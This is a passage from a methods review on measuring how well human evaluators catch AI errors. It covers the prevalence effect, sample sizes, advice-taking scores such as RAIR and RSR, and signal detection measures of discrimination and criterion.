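For a fixed number of verdicts, making the AI wrong in half the cases gives researchers equally good estimates of how evaluators treat right and wrong answers. At work, evaluators may face an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. Even if they catch the same share of errors, checking is very different because they see about 99 right answers for every wrong one.

An evaluator who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of right answers will reject 350 answers in a set of 1,000 that contains 500 errors, and 300 of those rejections will be justified. If the set contains only ten errors, the same evaluator will catch six of them and reject 99 right answers, so only six of the 105 rejections will be justified. If a colleague then rechecks every rejected answer, they will find nothing wrong about 94% of the time and may soon stop taking the rejections seriously.

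The catch rate itself may also change. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Researchers have also found it in searches for driving hazards and for signs of cancer in mammograms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it affects even trained radiologists and airport security officers.

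People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 10% raised misses from 42% to 60% and lowered false alarms from 2% to 0.4%. This suggests that people want more evidence before they report a rare target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as this kind of shift in criterion. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, because asking evaluators to flag errors more readily will not help much if their attention has drifted.

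Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same effect when people sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous and participants knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking the majority answer of seven people appeared to raise the miss rate slightly, because voting amplifies whichever answer the average person is more likely to give. An answer key based on a majority vote among people looking for rare errors could have the same weakness.

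Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. The platform mixed in other images and told people whether they had judged those correctly. When half of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the images without feedback but raised more false alarms. Practice rounds in an experiment could have a similar effect. If half the practice answers are wrong, evaluators may start the main task more suspicious than they would be at work.

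Visual search differs from checking an argument or a computer program, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But there is also a general reason to expect evaluators to check less when errors are rare, which is that checking takes time. Lijo models an evaluator who wants to minimise the total time that a task costs, including the time that someone later spends on errors that slipped through. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Let q be the AI's error rate, R the minutes needed to repair an error caught in time, and c the minutes an uncaught error costs later. The best checking time and the resulting catch rate are then

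checking time = κ ln(q/q†)

error catch rate = 1 − q†/q

where q† = κ/(c − R) is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile.

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an uncaught error wastes ten hours. Checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of outputs are wrong. If half are wrong, the evaluator should check for about 20 minutes and will catch 98% of the errors. If 1% are wrong, the evaluator should check for less than a minute and will catch only 15%. Only the error rate differs between the two cases, so a study with half the answers wrong could badly overestimate the catch rate at work, where errors are rarer.

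Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer whose instructions set a penalty for each check and each missed error. When told the error rate was 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs. When told it was 10% or higher, it checked every figure. In another test, 12 of 40 briefs contained a planted error. A reviewer told the true error rate of 30% caught all 12, while one told 3% caught three. Every miss happened because the reviewer did not look up the relevant figure. An expected error rate can therefore strongly affect detection, but Lijo draws no direct conclusions about people, who do not follow such instructions as literally.

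### Tests of error patterns and error rates with people

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, kept the error rate the same and changed the pattern of errors. They asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and then to reconsider after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Each person worked with two AI models. The researchers trained one on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so the second diagnosed dengue too often. They showed 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, although on test data the models were right 82% and 73% of the time.

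Average RAIR (switching to right advice) was 55% with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. Average RSR (resisting wrong advice) was 58% and 75% respectively. Participants knew that dengue was very rare in Europe, and von Felten and colleagues suggest that some noticed the AI's bias and stopped relying on it. Two sets of cases with the same error rate can therefore produce very different behaviour. Researchers who change the proportion of wrong answers should at least keep the mix of errors close to what the AI normally produces.

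*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) varied the error rate. Participants, 577 US adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Their average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were slightly lower when the failures were on easy diagrams ($0.23 against $0.25), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .161).

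If the tool had worked as often for participants as it did in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth $0.45 at a 10% error rate and $0.25 at 50%. The value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six. Participants wrote their own prompts, so they may have expected different success rates, but the comparison suggests that people respond only weakly to the error rates they see. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, so it does not show whether people became better or worse at finding errors.

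Neither experiment tested whether people catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare. A direct test would give two groups the same 40 wrong answers, mixed with 40 right answers for one group and 360 for the other. If both groups caught the same share of the errors, researchers could be more confident in the shorter, 80-answer test.

Testing at a 1% error rate takes many more verdicts. One evaluator would have to judge 4,000 cases to meet 40 errors. If 400 evaluators each judged 100 cases containing one error, each of the 40 errors could receive ten verdicts, but the test would require 40,000 verdicts in total. An organisation could instead plant errors in its evaluators' ordinary work, although planting many would make errors less rare. Planting errors to improve detection has not been a clear success in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting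 extra images with known targets did not raise detection above the level achieved when two people checked each image.

### Numbers of wrong cases and judges

The precision of an error catch rate depends on the number of wrong cases, and right ones add nothing to it. If one evaluator catches 24 of 40 errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. A 95% interval, which shows the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, is roughly

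c ± 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

where c is the catch rate and n the number of wrong cases. Here it runs from about 45% to 75%, which is too wide to tell a mediocre evaluator from a good one. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side would take about 370 wrong cases. Even an evaluator who catches all 40 errors could have a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

Collecting natural errors on this scale takes many outputs. An AI that is right 90% of the time has to produce about 400 answers to yield 40 wrong ones, and one that is right 99% of the time has to produce about 4,000. Comparing groups takes even more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group.

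Asking more people to judge the same cases is not enough to reach such numbers. If ten people judge 40 wrong answers, they produce 400 verdicts, but these are not 400 independent observations, because some errors are obvious to nearly everyone and others fool nearly everyone. Once a few people have missed an error, another miss adds little information.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of verdicts on each case and r is the correlation between two people's results on the same case. With ten people judging each case and r = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 400 verdicts give about as much information as 143 independent ones. The table shows several ways of collecting verdicts, assuming the same correlation and a 60% catch rate.

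| Wrong cases | Verdicts on each | Total verdicts | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 45–75% |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 | 52–68% |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 192 | 53–67% |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 222 | 54–66% |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 333 | 55–65% |

Going from 10 to 100 people per case hardly helps. At this correlation, 40 cases can never give more precision than 200 independent verdicts, however many people judge them, because the limit is the number of cases divided by r. Spreading 400 verdicts over 200 cases gives a narrower interval than collecting 4,000 verdicts on 40 cases. The calculation accounts for similarity between verdicts on the same case but not between verdicts by the same person, so the true intervals are somewhat wider.

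Whether to add cases or people depends on which vary more. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 people judged AI answers to 48 questions. The study converted the probability they gave to the right answer into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. The standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people. If the typical probability is 60%, a question one standard deviation harder or easier changes it to 39% or 78%, while a person one standard deviation weaker or stronger changes it only to 53% or 67%.

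These figures are a reason to add more cases before adding more people. With 48 questions and 106 people, differences between questions contribute about 19 times as much variance to the overall average as differences between people. The shortage of cases is worse for wrong answers, because the AI was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions. With r = 0.2, verdicts on those 12 would count for no more than 60 independent verdicts, however many people gave them.

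The figures may not apply directly to error catch rates, though. People found it much easier to reach the right answer when the AI had given it, so some of the variation between questions probably reflects whether the AI was right. The variation could be smaller among wrong answers alone. The researchers also invited back only people who had done well enough on a short version of the task, and a less selected group might vary more. A pilot study with the intended evaluators and only wrong answers would give better figures for planning.

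When researchers compare two groups of people, adding people can help more than adding cases. If both groups judge the same cases, a hard case lowers the catch rate in both, so much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. Differences between people do not cancel in this way, because each group consists of different people. Such a study needs enough people to balance the groups and enough cases to show that any benefit is not limited to a few cases.

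Mixed-effects models can account for people and cases together. For a study of error detection, such a model might be

log-odds of catching the error = average + effect of the AI display + person's deviation + case's deviation

The model treats the people and cases in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Its interval for the effect of the display accounts for the different people and errors that another study would use. Analyzing the verdicts as if they were independent would usually give an interval that is too narrow.

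No statistical model can make up for having very few people or cases. An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues had four questions per person, and some of the fuller models failed to produce a stable estimate. Lijo simulated a study of working time in which 16 people each complete 15 tasks and AI helps some people more than others. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time when the analysis ignored which tasks belonged to the same person. A common correction raised this to 91%. Only a method designed for small numbers of people reached 95%. It repeats the analysis, leaving out one person at a time.

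## Scoring changes of mind after AI advice

A two-stage study records three answers for each case: the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. The simplest scores measure only how much people change their answers. Better scores also measure whether the change was an improvement.

### Weight of advice and switch fraction

For numerical answers, the usual score is the weight of advice:

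weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone estimates a flight distance at 400 km, receives advice that it is 500 km, and gives a final estimate of 450 km. The person has moved halfway to the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it.

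People typically move less than half of the way from their initial estimate to the advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. People evidently respond to an adviser's reputation, but these averages do not show whether they notice when a particular piece of advice is wrong.

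The weight of advice does not show whether a change of mind improved the answer, because the formula leaves out the true answer. If an evaluator first estimates a distance at 400 km, sees the AI's estimate of 500 km and moves to 450 km, the weight is 0.5 whatever the real distance is. That move halves the error if the real distance is 500 km, but adds a 50 km error to a correct estimate if it is 400 km.

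Different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as a typical average, which could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or that 30% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked people to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The weights tended to form two clusters, a larger one for people who adopted the AI's estimate and a smaller one for people who kept their own.

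The formula is also undefined when the advice is the same as the first answer, and it gives extreme values when the two are close. *Belief Revision and Delusions* excluded 2.33% of answers because they were identical to the advice. In the jar experiment, someone who went from 600 to 4,480 after the AI suggested 544 would have a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped all weights above 5 or below −5.

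When people choose between fixed options, they cannot move part of the way, so researchers count switches instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as follows:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

Suppose a person answers 100 questions with two options each, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The person's first answer is right on 50 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, so the person and the AI disagree on 40 questions. The AI is right on 30 of these, and the person switches to its answer on 24. The person is right on the other 10 but switches on six. The switch fraction is 30 out of 40, or 75%.

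Someone who switched in all 30 cases where the AI was right, and in none of the others, would also have a switch fraction of 75%. So would someone who switched in 20 of the 30 and in all ten of the others. The first person's final accuracy would be 90% and the second's would be 70%. Like the weight of advice, the switch fraction does not distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice.

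Readers also need to check which denominator a study uses. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of switches by all the advice given, including advice that matched the first answer. By that definition, the figure for the 100 questions is 30% instead of 75%.

### Deriving RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues base RAIR and RSR on a table of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong answers. The last column below divides the 100 questions among these sequences, assuming that the person never changes an answer that matches the AI's.

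| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Schemmer and colleagues' term | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive AI reliance | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Negative self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Positive self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative AI reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Right | None | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | None | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None | 10 |
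| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None | 0 |

The top two rows give RAIR, and the next two give RSR:

RAIR = positive AI reliance ÷ (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance) = 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8

RSR = positive self-reliance ÷ (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance) = 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4

This person usually accepts a correction but gives up most of the right answers that the AI contradicts.

Neither ratio includes the bottom four rows. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give two reasons for leaving them out. If all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the person drops an answer that the AI has confirmed, the new answer follows neither the AI nor the person's first judgement, so it is hard to call it reliance. They also see an ethical difference between a person who gives up a right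 answer because of the AI and one who would have been wrong anyway.

The final accuracy is 78%, from 50 + 24 + 4 right answers. That is much better than the person's first answers (60%) but slightly worse than the AI-alone baseline of 80%. Compared with accepting all the advice, holding firm saved four right answers and lost six. Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for beating the AI:

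RSR × (cases where only the person was right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

Here the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.2 × 30 = 6. To beat the AI with the same RAIR, the person would have to hold firm in at least seven of the ten cases instead of four. With the same RSR, the person could also beat the AI by switching in 27 of the 30 cases instead of 24, for a final accuracy of 81%.

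RSR is easily confused with the error catch rate, which is the share of all wrong AI answers that the person ends up rejecting. Here the person rejected four of 20, so the error catch rate is 20%, half of RSR. The term "over-reliance" is also confusing because its meaning varies between naming schemes, which Raees and Papangelis compare. Traditionally, it means ending up with any wrong AI answer, which happened in 16 of 20 cases. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the person was right at first, which happened in six of the ten cases where a right first answer met wrong advice. Cabitza and colleagues call a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one "beneficial over-reliance", so their use of the term includes the 24 cases in which the AI's advice corrected the person.

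### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues first tried out the ratios on hotel reviews. Their 2022 and 2023 papers each describe an experiment with 200 online participants. The design and the ratios match, so the two papers appear to report the same experiment.

Participants judged whether each review was genuine or a fake written by a paid online worker. They answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was a text classifier that was right on 86% of reviews, but the researchers selected reviews so that each participant saw eight correct verdicts and eight wrong ones. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. About half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's verdict.

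| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 100 | 99 |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, people given no explanations switched after 29.6% of the right verdicts that contradicted them and 28.1% of the wrong ones, which gives the RSR of 72%. They were reluctant to change their minds whether or not the AI was right, and having to answer first may have contributed to this. It is therefore doubtful that the RSR shows people could recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest.

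The explanations raised RAIR (p = .05) but did not significantly change RSR (p = .54). Advice lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in the group without explanations and raised it by 2.4 points in the group with them, a significant difference (p = .02). The explanations therefore probably helped people choose when to switch, but the benefit was small. Even with explanations, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones.

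The two papers differ on what counts as appropriate reliance. The 2022 paper compares both ratios with 0.5, the result of random guessing between two options. That baseline is right only for someone who switches at random half of the time. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will average a RAIR of 0.3 and an RSR of 0.7. The two ratios add up to 1 on average however often someone switches at random, so a total above 1 is better evidence that people switch at the right times than a comparison with 0.5. The totals in the experiment were 1.01 without explanations and 1.08 with them.

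The 2023 paper instead requires the final accuracy to exceed both the person's initial accuracy and the AI's. In the example of the 100 questions, a person with a RAIR of 0.9 and an RSR of 0.4 would reach 81% accuracy, which meets the 2023 definition but not the 2022 one, because the RSR is below 0.5.

### Combining the ratios

Groups are hard to compare on two ratios when one rises and the other falls, so later researchers have looked for a single score. He et al. use accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. For the 100 questions, it is 28 out of 40, or 70%. A person who always switched to the AI's answer would score 75%, because the AI is right in three quarters of the disagreements. Like overall accuracy, the score can therefore rise without any gain in skill.

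Bo and colleagues divide RAIR by 1 − RSR to compare how often people switch after right and wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they switch equally often after both. For the 100 questions, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33.

They used this score to test ways of presenting advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In one part of the experiment, 400 people tried difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test, and the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong. With ordinary advice, RAIR was 0.66 and RSR was 0.44, for a combined score of 1.17. Adding a sentence that reminded people to verify the information raised RAIR to 0.71, RSR to 0.56 and the combined score to 1.62 (p = .04). Highlighting the words the model was unsure about raised RSR more, to 0.62, but RAIR was only 0.52, and the combined score of 1.35 was not significantly better than with ordinary advice. The highlighting would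 therefore have ranked above the reminder if the study had reported only RSR.

The combined score has its own flaw, which is that it doesn't measure how often someone follows the AI's advice. Someone who switches after 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice scores 2. Someone who switches after 10% and 5% also scores 2, despite hardly using the AI. On the 100 questions, their average final accuracies would be 80% and 62.5%.

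Campagner and colleagues propose a larger set of measures. Two of them replace the ratios with odds. Their score for automation bias, the tendency to let wrong advice override one's own right answer, compares the odds of giving up a right answer with the odds of keeping it when the AI is wrong:

automation bias = [6 ÷ (100 − 6)] ÷ [4 ÷ (100 − 4)] = 1.53

Values well above 1 mean that the person usually follows wrong advice over their own right answer. The score for self-anchoring bias, the tendency to stick to a wrong answer when the AI is right, is 0.20. Campagner and colleagues argue that these scores can be more precise than RAIR and RSR because they use all 100 cases. But the other 90 cases don't show how the person responds to wrong advice that contradicts a right answer. The automation bias score is close to six divided by four, and it would have fallen to 1 if one of the six decisions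 had gone the other way.

Another of their measures does use the cases where the person and the AI first agree. It counts the share of all cases in which one of these things happens:

- the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one;
- the person keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong;
- the person corrects a mistake that the AI shares;
- the person and the AI are both right, and the person becomes more confident;
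- the person and the AI are both wrong, and the person becomes less confident.

This gives people credit for doubting a shared mistake, which RAIR and RSR never do, but changes in confidence can outweigh everything else in the score. For the 100 questions, the score could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, depending on how confidence changes in the 60 cases of agreement. A person who becomes more confident whenever the AI agrees would score 78% without checking any shared answer. A person who starts out completely confident cannot become more so, and would get no credit for the 50 cases where both are right.

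Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies with a total of more than 300 clinicians. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 scans. Their final answers agreed with the AI's in 71% of cases, but they had changed their minds in only 6%. The self-anchoring score was 6.94 and the automation bias score was 0.02, so the radiologists mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The agreement rate was almost the same (72%) in a study of spinal X-rays, so it could not show that the seven orthopaedists changed their minds much more often (in 24% of cases) and had a self-anchoring score of only 0.20.

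They also compare their confidence-based measure with the result expected by chance. The clinicians did worse than chance in three of the four studies, but the calculation assumes that confidence goes up half the time and down the other half. Clinicians rated their confidence on short scales, so many ratings probably stayed the same. Unchanged ratings earn no credit, which could push the score below "chance" even if the clinicians used the advice sensibly.

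### Weaknesses of the ratios

A more trusting person will have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR without being any better at telling right advice from wrong. On the 100 questions, someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements has an average RAIR of 0.6 and an average RSR of 0.4. At 80%, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and the two effects were similar in size. Researchers who report only one of the ratios can therefore mistake a change in trust for a change in skill. At least one of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used RAIR without RSR.

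People can score a total well above 1 without examining the advice. RAIR covers cases where the person was wrong at first, and RSR covers cases where the person was right. Because people are often less sure of their wrong answers, someone who switches whenever they feel unsure, without reading the AI's reasons, will switch more often when the AI is right. This is a sensible way to use advice, but it depends on people knowing when they might be wrong, not on their spotting the AI's errors.

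Because the person's first answers decide which cases count, the ratios are hard to compare between people of different ability. Suppose training raises the number of right first answers from 50 to 70 out of the 80 questions the AI gets right. The ten questions the person still gets wrong at first are likely to be the hardest, and the person might switch to the AI's answer on only six. RAIR would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, although the person would end up right on 76 of the 80 instead of 74.

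The number of cases behind each ratio can also be very small. An RSR of 0.4 based on ten cases has a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.7. In the hotel-review experiment, each participant saw eight wrong verdicts and was right at first about 55% of the time, so each person's RSR depended on only four or five decisions. If the AI had been wrong at its normal rate, each person would have made about one such decision, and many would have had no RSR.

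Because the ratios leave out shared mistakes, they can also miss improvements. If the person rechecked the ten questions that they and the AI both got wrong and corrected five, final accuracy would rise from 78% to 83%. That is better than the AI alone, but RAIR and RSR would stay the same. Schemmer and colleagues' condition for beating the AI would also give the wrong result, since it assumes that nothing changes when the two agree. Shared mistakes may be the most important cases for someone whose job is to catch errors.

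When a question has more than two options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' formulas leave these cases out too. Bo and colleagues, whose logic questions had five options, include them in RSR. They count keeping a wrong answer as good self-reliance if the AI's answer was also wrong, because switching would not have helped. Such cases were probably common, since only 36% of first answers were right. RSR in their experiment therefore measures something different from RSR in the hotel reviews.

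Extra options also make it harder to tell which answer people switched to when they gave up a right one. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, which had three possible diseases, someone who gave up a right diagnosis may have switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis or to the third disease. Either choice lowers RSR by the same amount.

Numerical answers require another decision, which is how far a person must move before it counts as relying on the AI. Bo and colleagues tried three thresholds on the estimates from the jar experiment. These are the results for people who saw ordinary advice:

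| Movement that counts as reliance | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of the way | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| More than 50% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| More than 99% | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The same people making the same estimates appear far too trusting by one definition and rather stubborn by another.

Participants may switch answers without changing their minds. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for a right answer at either stage, and they note that participants may have hedged by giving a different answer each time. Paying only for the final answer would remove that incentive but give people less reason to try hard on the first answer.

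Despite these weaknesses, there is a good case for reporting the two ratios. They are simple to count, and they show whether people lose accuracy by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. They require no assumptions about how people weigh evidence or what they know about the AI. Decision theorists object that a reasonable choice can still turn out wrong, but measuring how reasonable a choice was requires a model of the decision, and people can disagree about the model. If a study also publishes the counts for all eight sequences, readers can work out the error catch rate, the false rejection rate and the number of shared mistakes that people corrected.

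## Separating error detection from readiness to accept

Evaluators who grow more suspicious of an AI will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its right answers, while those who get better at checking can catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. The error catch rate rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Signal detection theory measures discrimination, which is how well an evaluator distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, separately from criterion, which is how readily the evaluator accepts an answer. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, and researchers have since applied it to medical diagnosis, jury decisions and factory inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

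### Impressions and thresholds

The theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator an impression of how wrong it seems. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average, but some correct outputs seem more wrong than some wrong ones. A correct proof may take an odd route, a false one may read smoothly, and the evaluator's attention varies. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl, which may signal a threat or concentration. The evaluator therefore has to choose a threshold and reject every output that seems more wrong than that.

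In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions left by right outputs form a normal distribution, or bell curve. Those left by wrong outputs form a curve of the same width, further along the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which measures discrimination. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the evaluator cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the evaluator rejects only outputs that seem clearly wrong.

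Nobody can observe these impressions, but researchers can work out both numbers from the evaluator's verdicts. The error catch rate is the share of the wrong-output curve that lies above the threshold, and the false rejection rate is the share of the right-output curve that lies above it. The function z turns such shares into positions on a normal curve: a share p of the curve lies below the point z(p) standard deviations from its mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that amount to

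d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Evaluator B, who catches 60% of errors and rejects 10% of right answers, has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 and a c of 0.51. Evaluator C, who accepts 80% of answers at random, has a d′ of 0. The table also includes evaluator D, who catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of right answers. The AI is again right 80% of the time.

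| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error catch rate | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 68% | 66% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 0 | 1.53 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.84 | −0.51 |

B and D are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but D rejects answers on weaker evidence. Yet D's share of correct verdicts is much lower than B's and even slightly lower than that of C, who does not read the answers.

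Knowing which number has changed helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes, according to Stanislaw and Todorov. They also cite research in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. New instructions could likewise move an evaluator from B's rates to D's without raising d′.

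Training may improve discrimination. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports that analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 (p = .003) after a session that showed them 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. That imbalance could also have made them readier to call any image AI-generated, but the 0.12 fall in c was not statistically significant (p = .23). Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from better discrimination.

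### The best threshold

Whether B's threshold is better than D's depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, it makes sense to reject any answer with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being wrong, because accepting it would do more harm on average.

To turn this into a value of c, the theory uses a ratio, β, which compares how likely an impression is if the output is wrong with how likely it is if the output is right. An evaluator should reject an output when this ratio is above

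β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a missed error)

which puts the best criterion at

c* = ln(β*) ÷ d′

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the first formula that also counts the benefits of correct verdicts.

When 20% of answers are wrong and missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, β* is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. For an evaluator with B's d′, the best c is then −0.60, which gives a catch rate of about 91% and a false rejection rate of about 43%, close to D's. If the two mistakes are equally bad, β* is 4 and the best c is 0.90, which gives a catch rate of only 45% and a false rejection rate of 5%.

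The table shows the total cost for the 200 answers, counting each false rejection as one unit.

| | B | D | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed errors | 16 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| False rejections | 16 | 64 | 0 | 160 |
| Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 32 | 68 | 40 | 160 |
| Cost if a missed error costs 10 | 176 | 104 | 400 | 160 |

B is the better evaluator when missing an error is as bad as rejecting a correct answer. When missing an error is ten times as bad, discarding all 200 answers would do less harm than using B's verdicts, although B has the ability to do as well as D.

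The best threshold for rejecting an answer also rises as errors become rarer. If only 1% of answers are wrong and missing an error is still ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, an evaluator with B's d′ should catch 23% of errors and reject 1.2% of right answers. A low catch rate is then not a sign of carelessness, and telling the evaluator to reject more answers would make the overall result worse. Better discrimination would help, since an evaluator with a d′ of 3 who used the best threshold would catch 77% of errors with the same 1.2% of false rejections.

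People seem to move their thresholds in this direction. In the visual-search experiment from *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the average error rates give a d′ of 2.26 when targets were common and 2.40 when they were rare, while c rose from 0.93 to 1.45. People missed more of the rare targets even though they were no worse at telling them from other objects.

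The criterion people use in an experiment may therefore differ from the one they would use at work. Their d′ is more likely to carry over, although it also depends on how much time and effort they put into checking.

### Applying d′ to changes of mind

Signal detection theory can also combine RAIR and RSR. When a question has two options and the person's first answer differs from the AI's, exactly one of them is right. RAIR is then the rate at which people follow right advice, and 1 − RSR is the rate at which they follow wrong advice, so that

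d′ = z(RAIR) − z(1 − RSR)

The measure d′ is more informative than either ratio alone, because a general increase in willingness to switch raises both. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, d′ was about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, both close to the zero that random switching would give.

Like the two ratios, a d′ based on disagreements leaves out the errors that the person and the AI share. For the person who answered 100 questions with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.4, d′ is 0.59 on the disagreements and 0.60 over all 100 AI answers. If the person corrected five of the ten shared errors, d′ over all the answers would rise to 1.31, but d′ on the disagreements would stay at 0.59.

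Researchers differ in what they count as a "hit", the signal detection term for a correct "yes" response. Peh and colleagues count correcting an error, while Berger and colleagues count following correct advice. The choice doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check which definition each paper uses. B's c of 0.51 would be −0.51 under Berger and colleagues' definition, but either way it means B leans towards accepting. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the sign again.

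### The ROC curve

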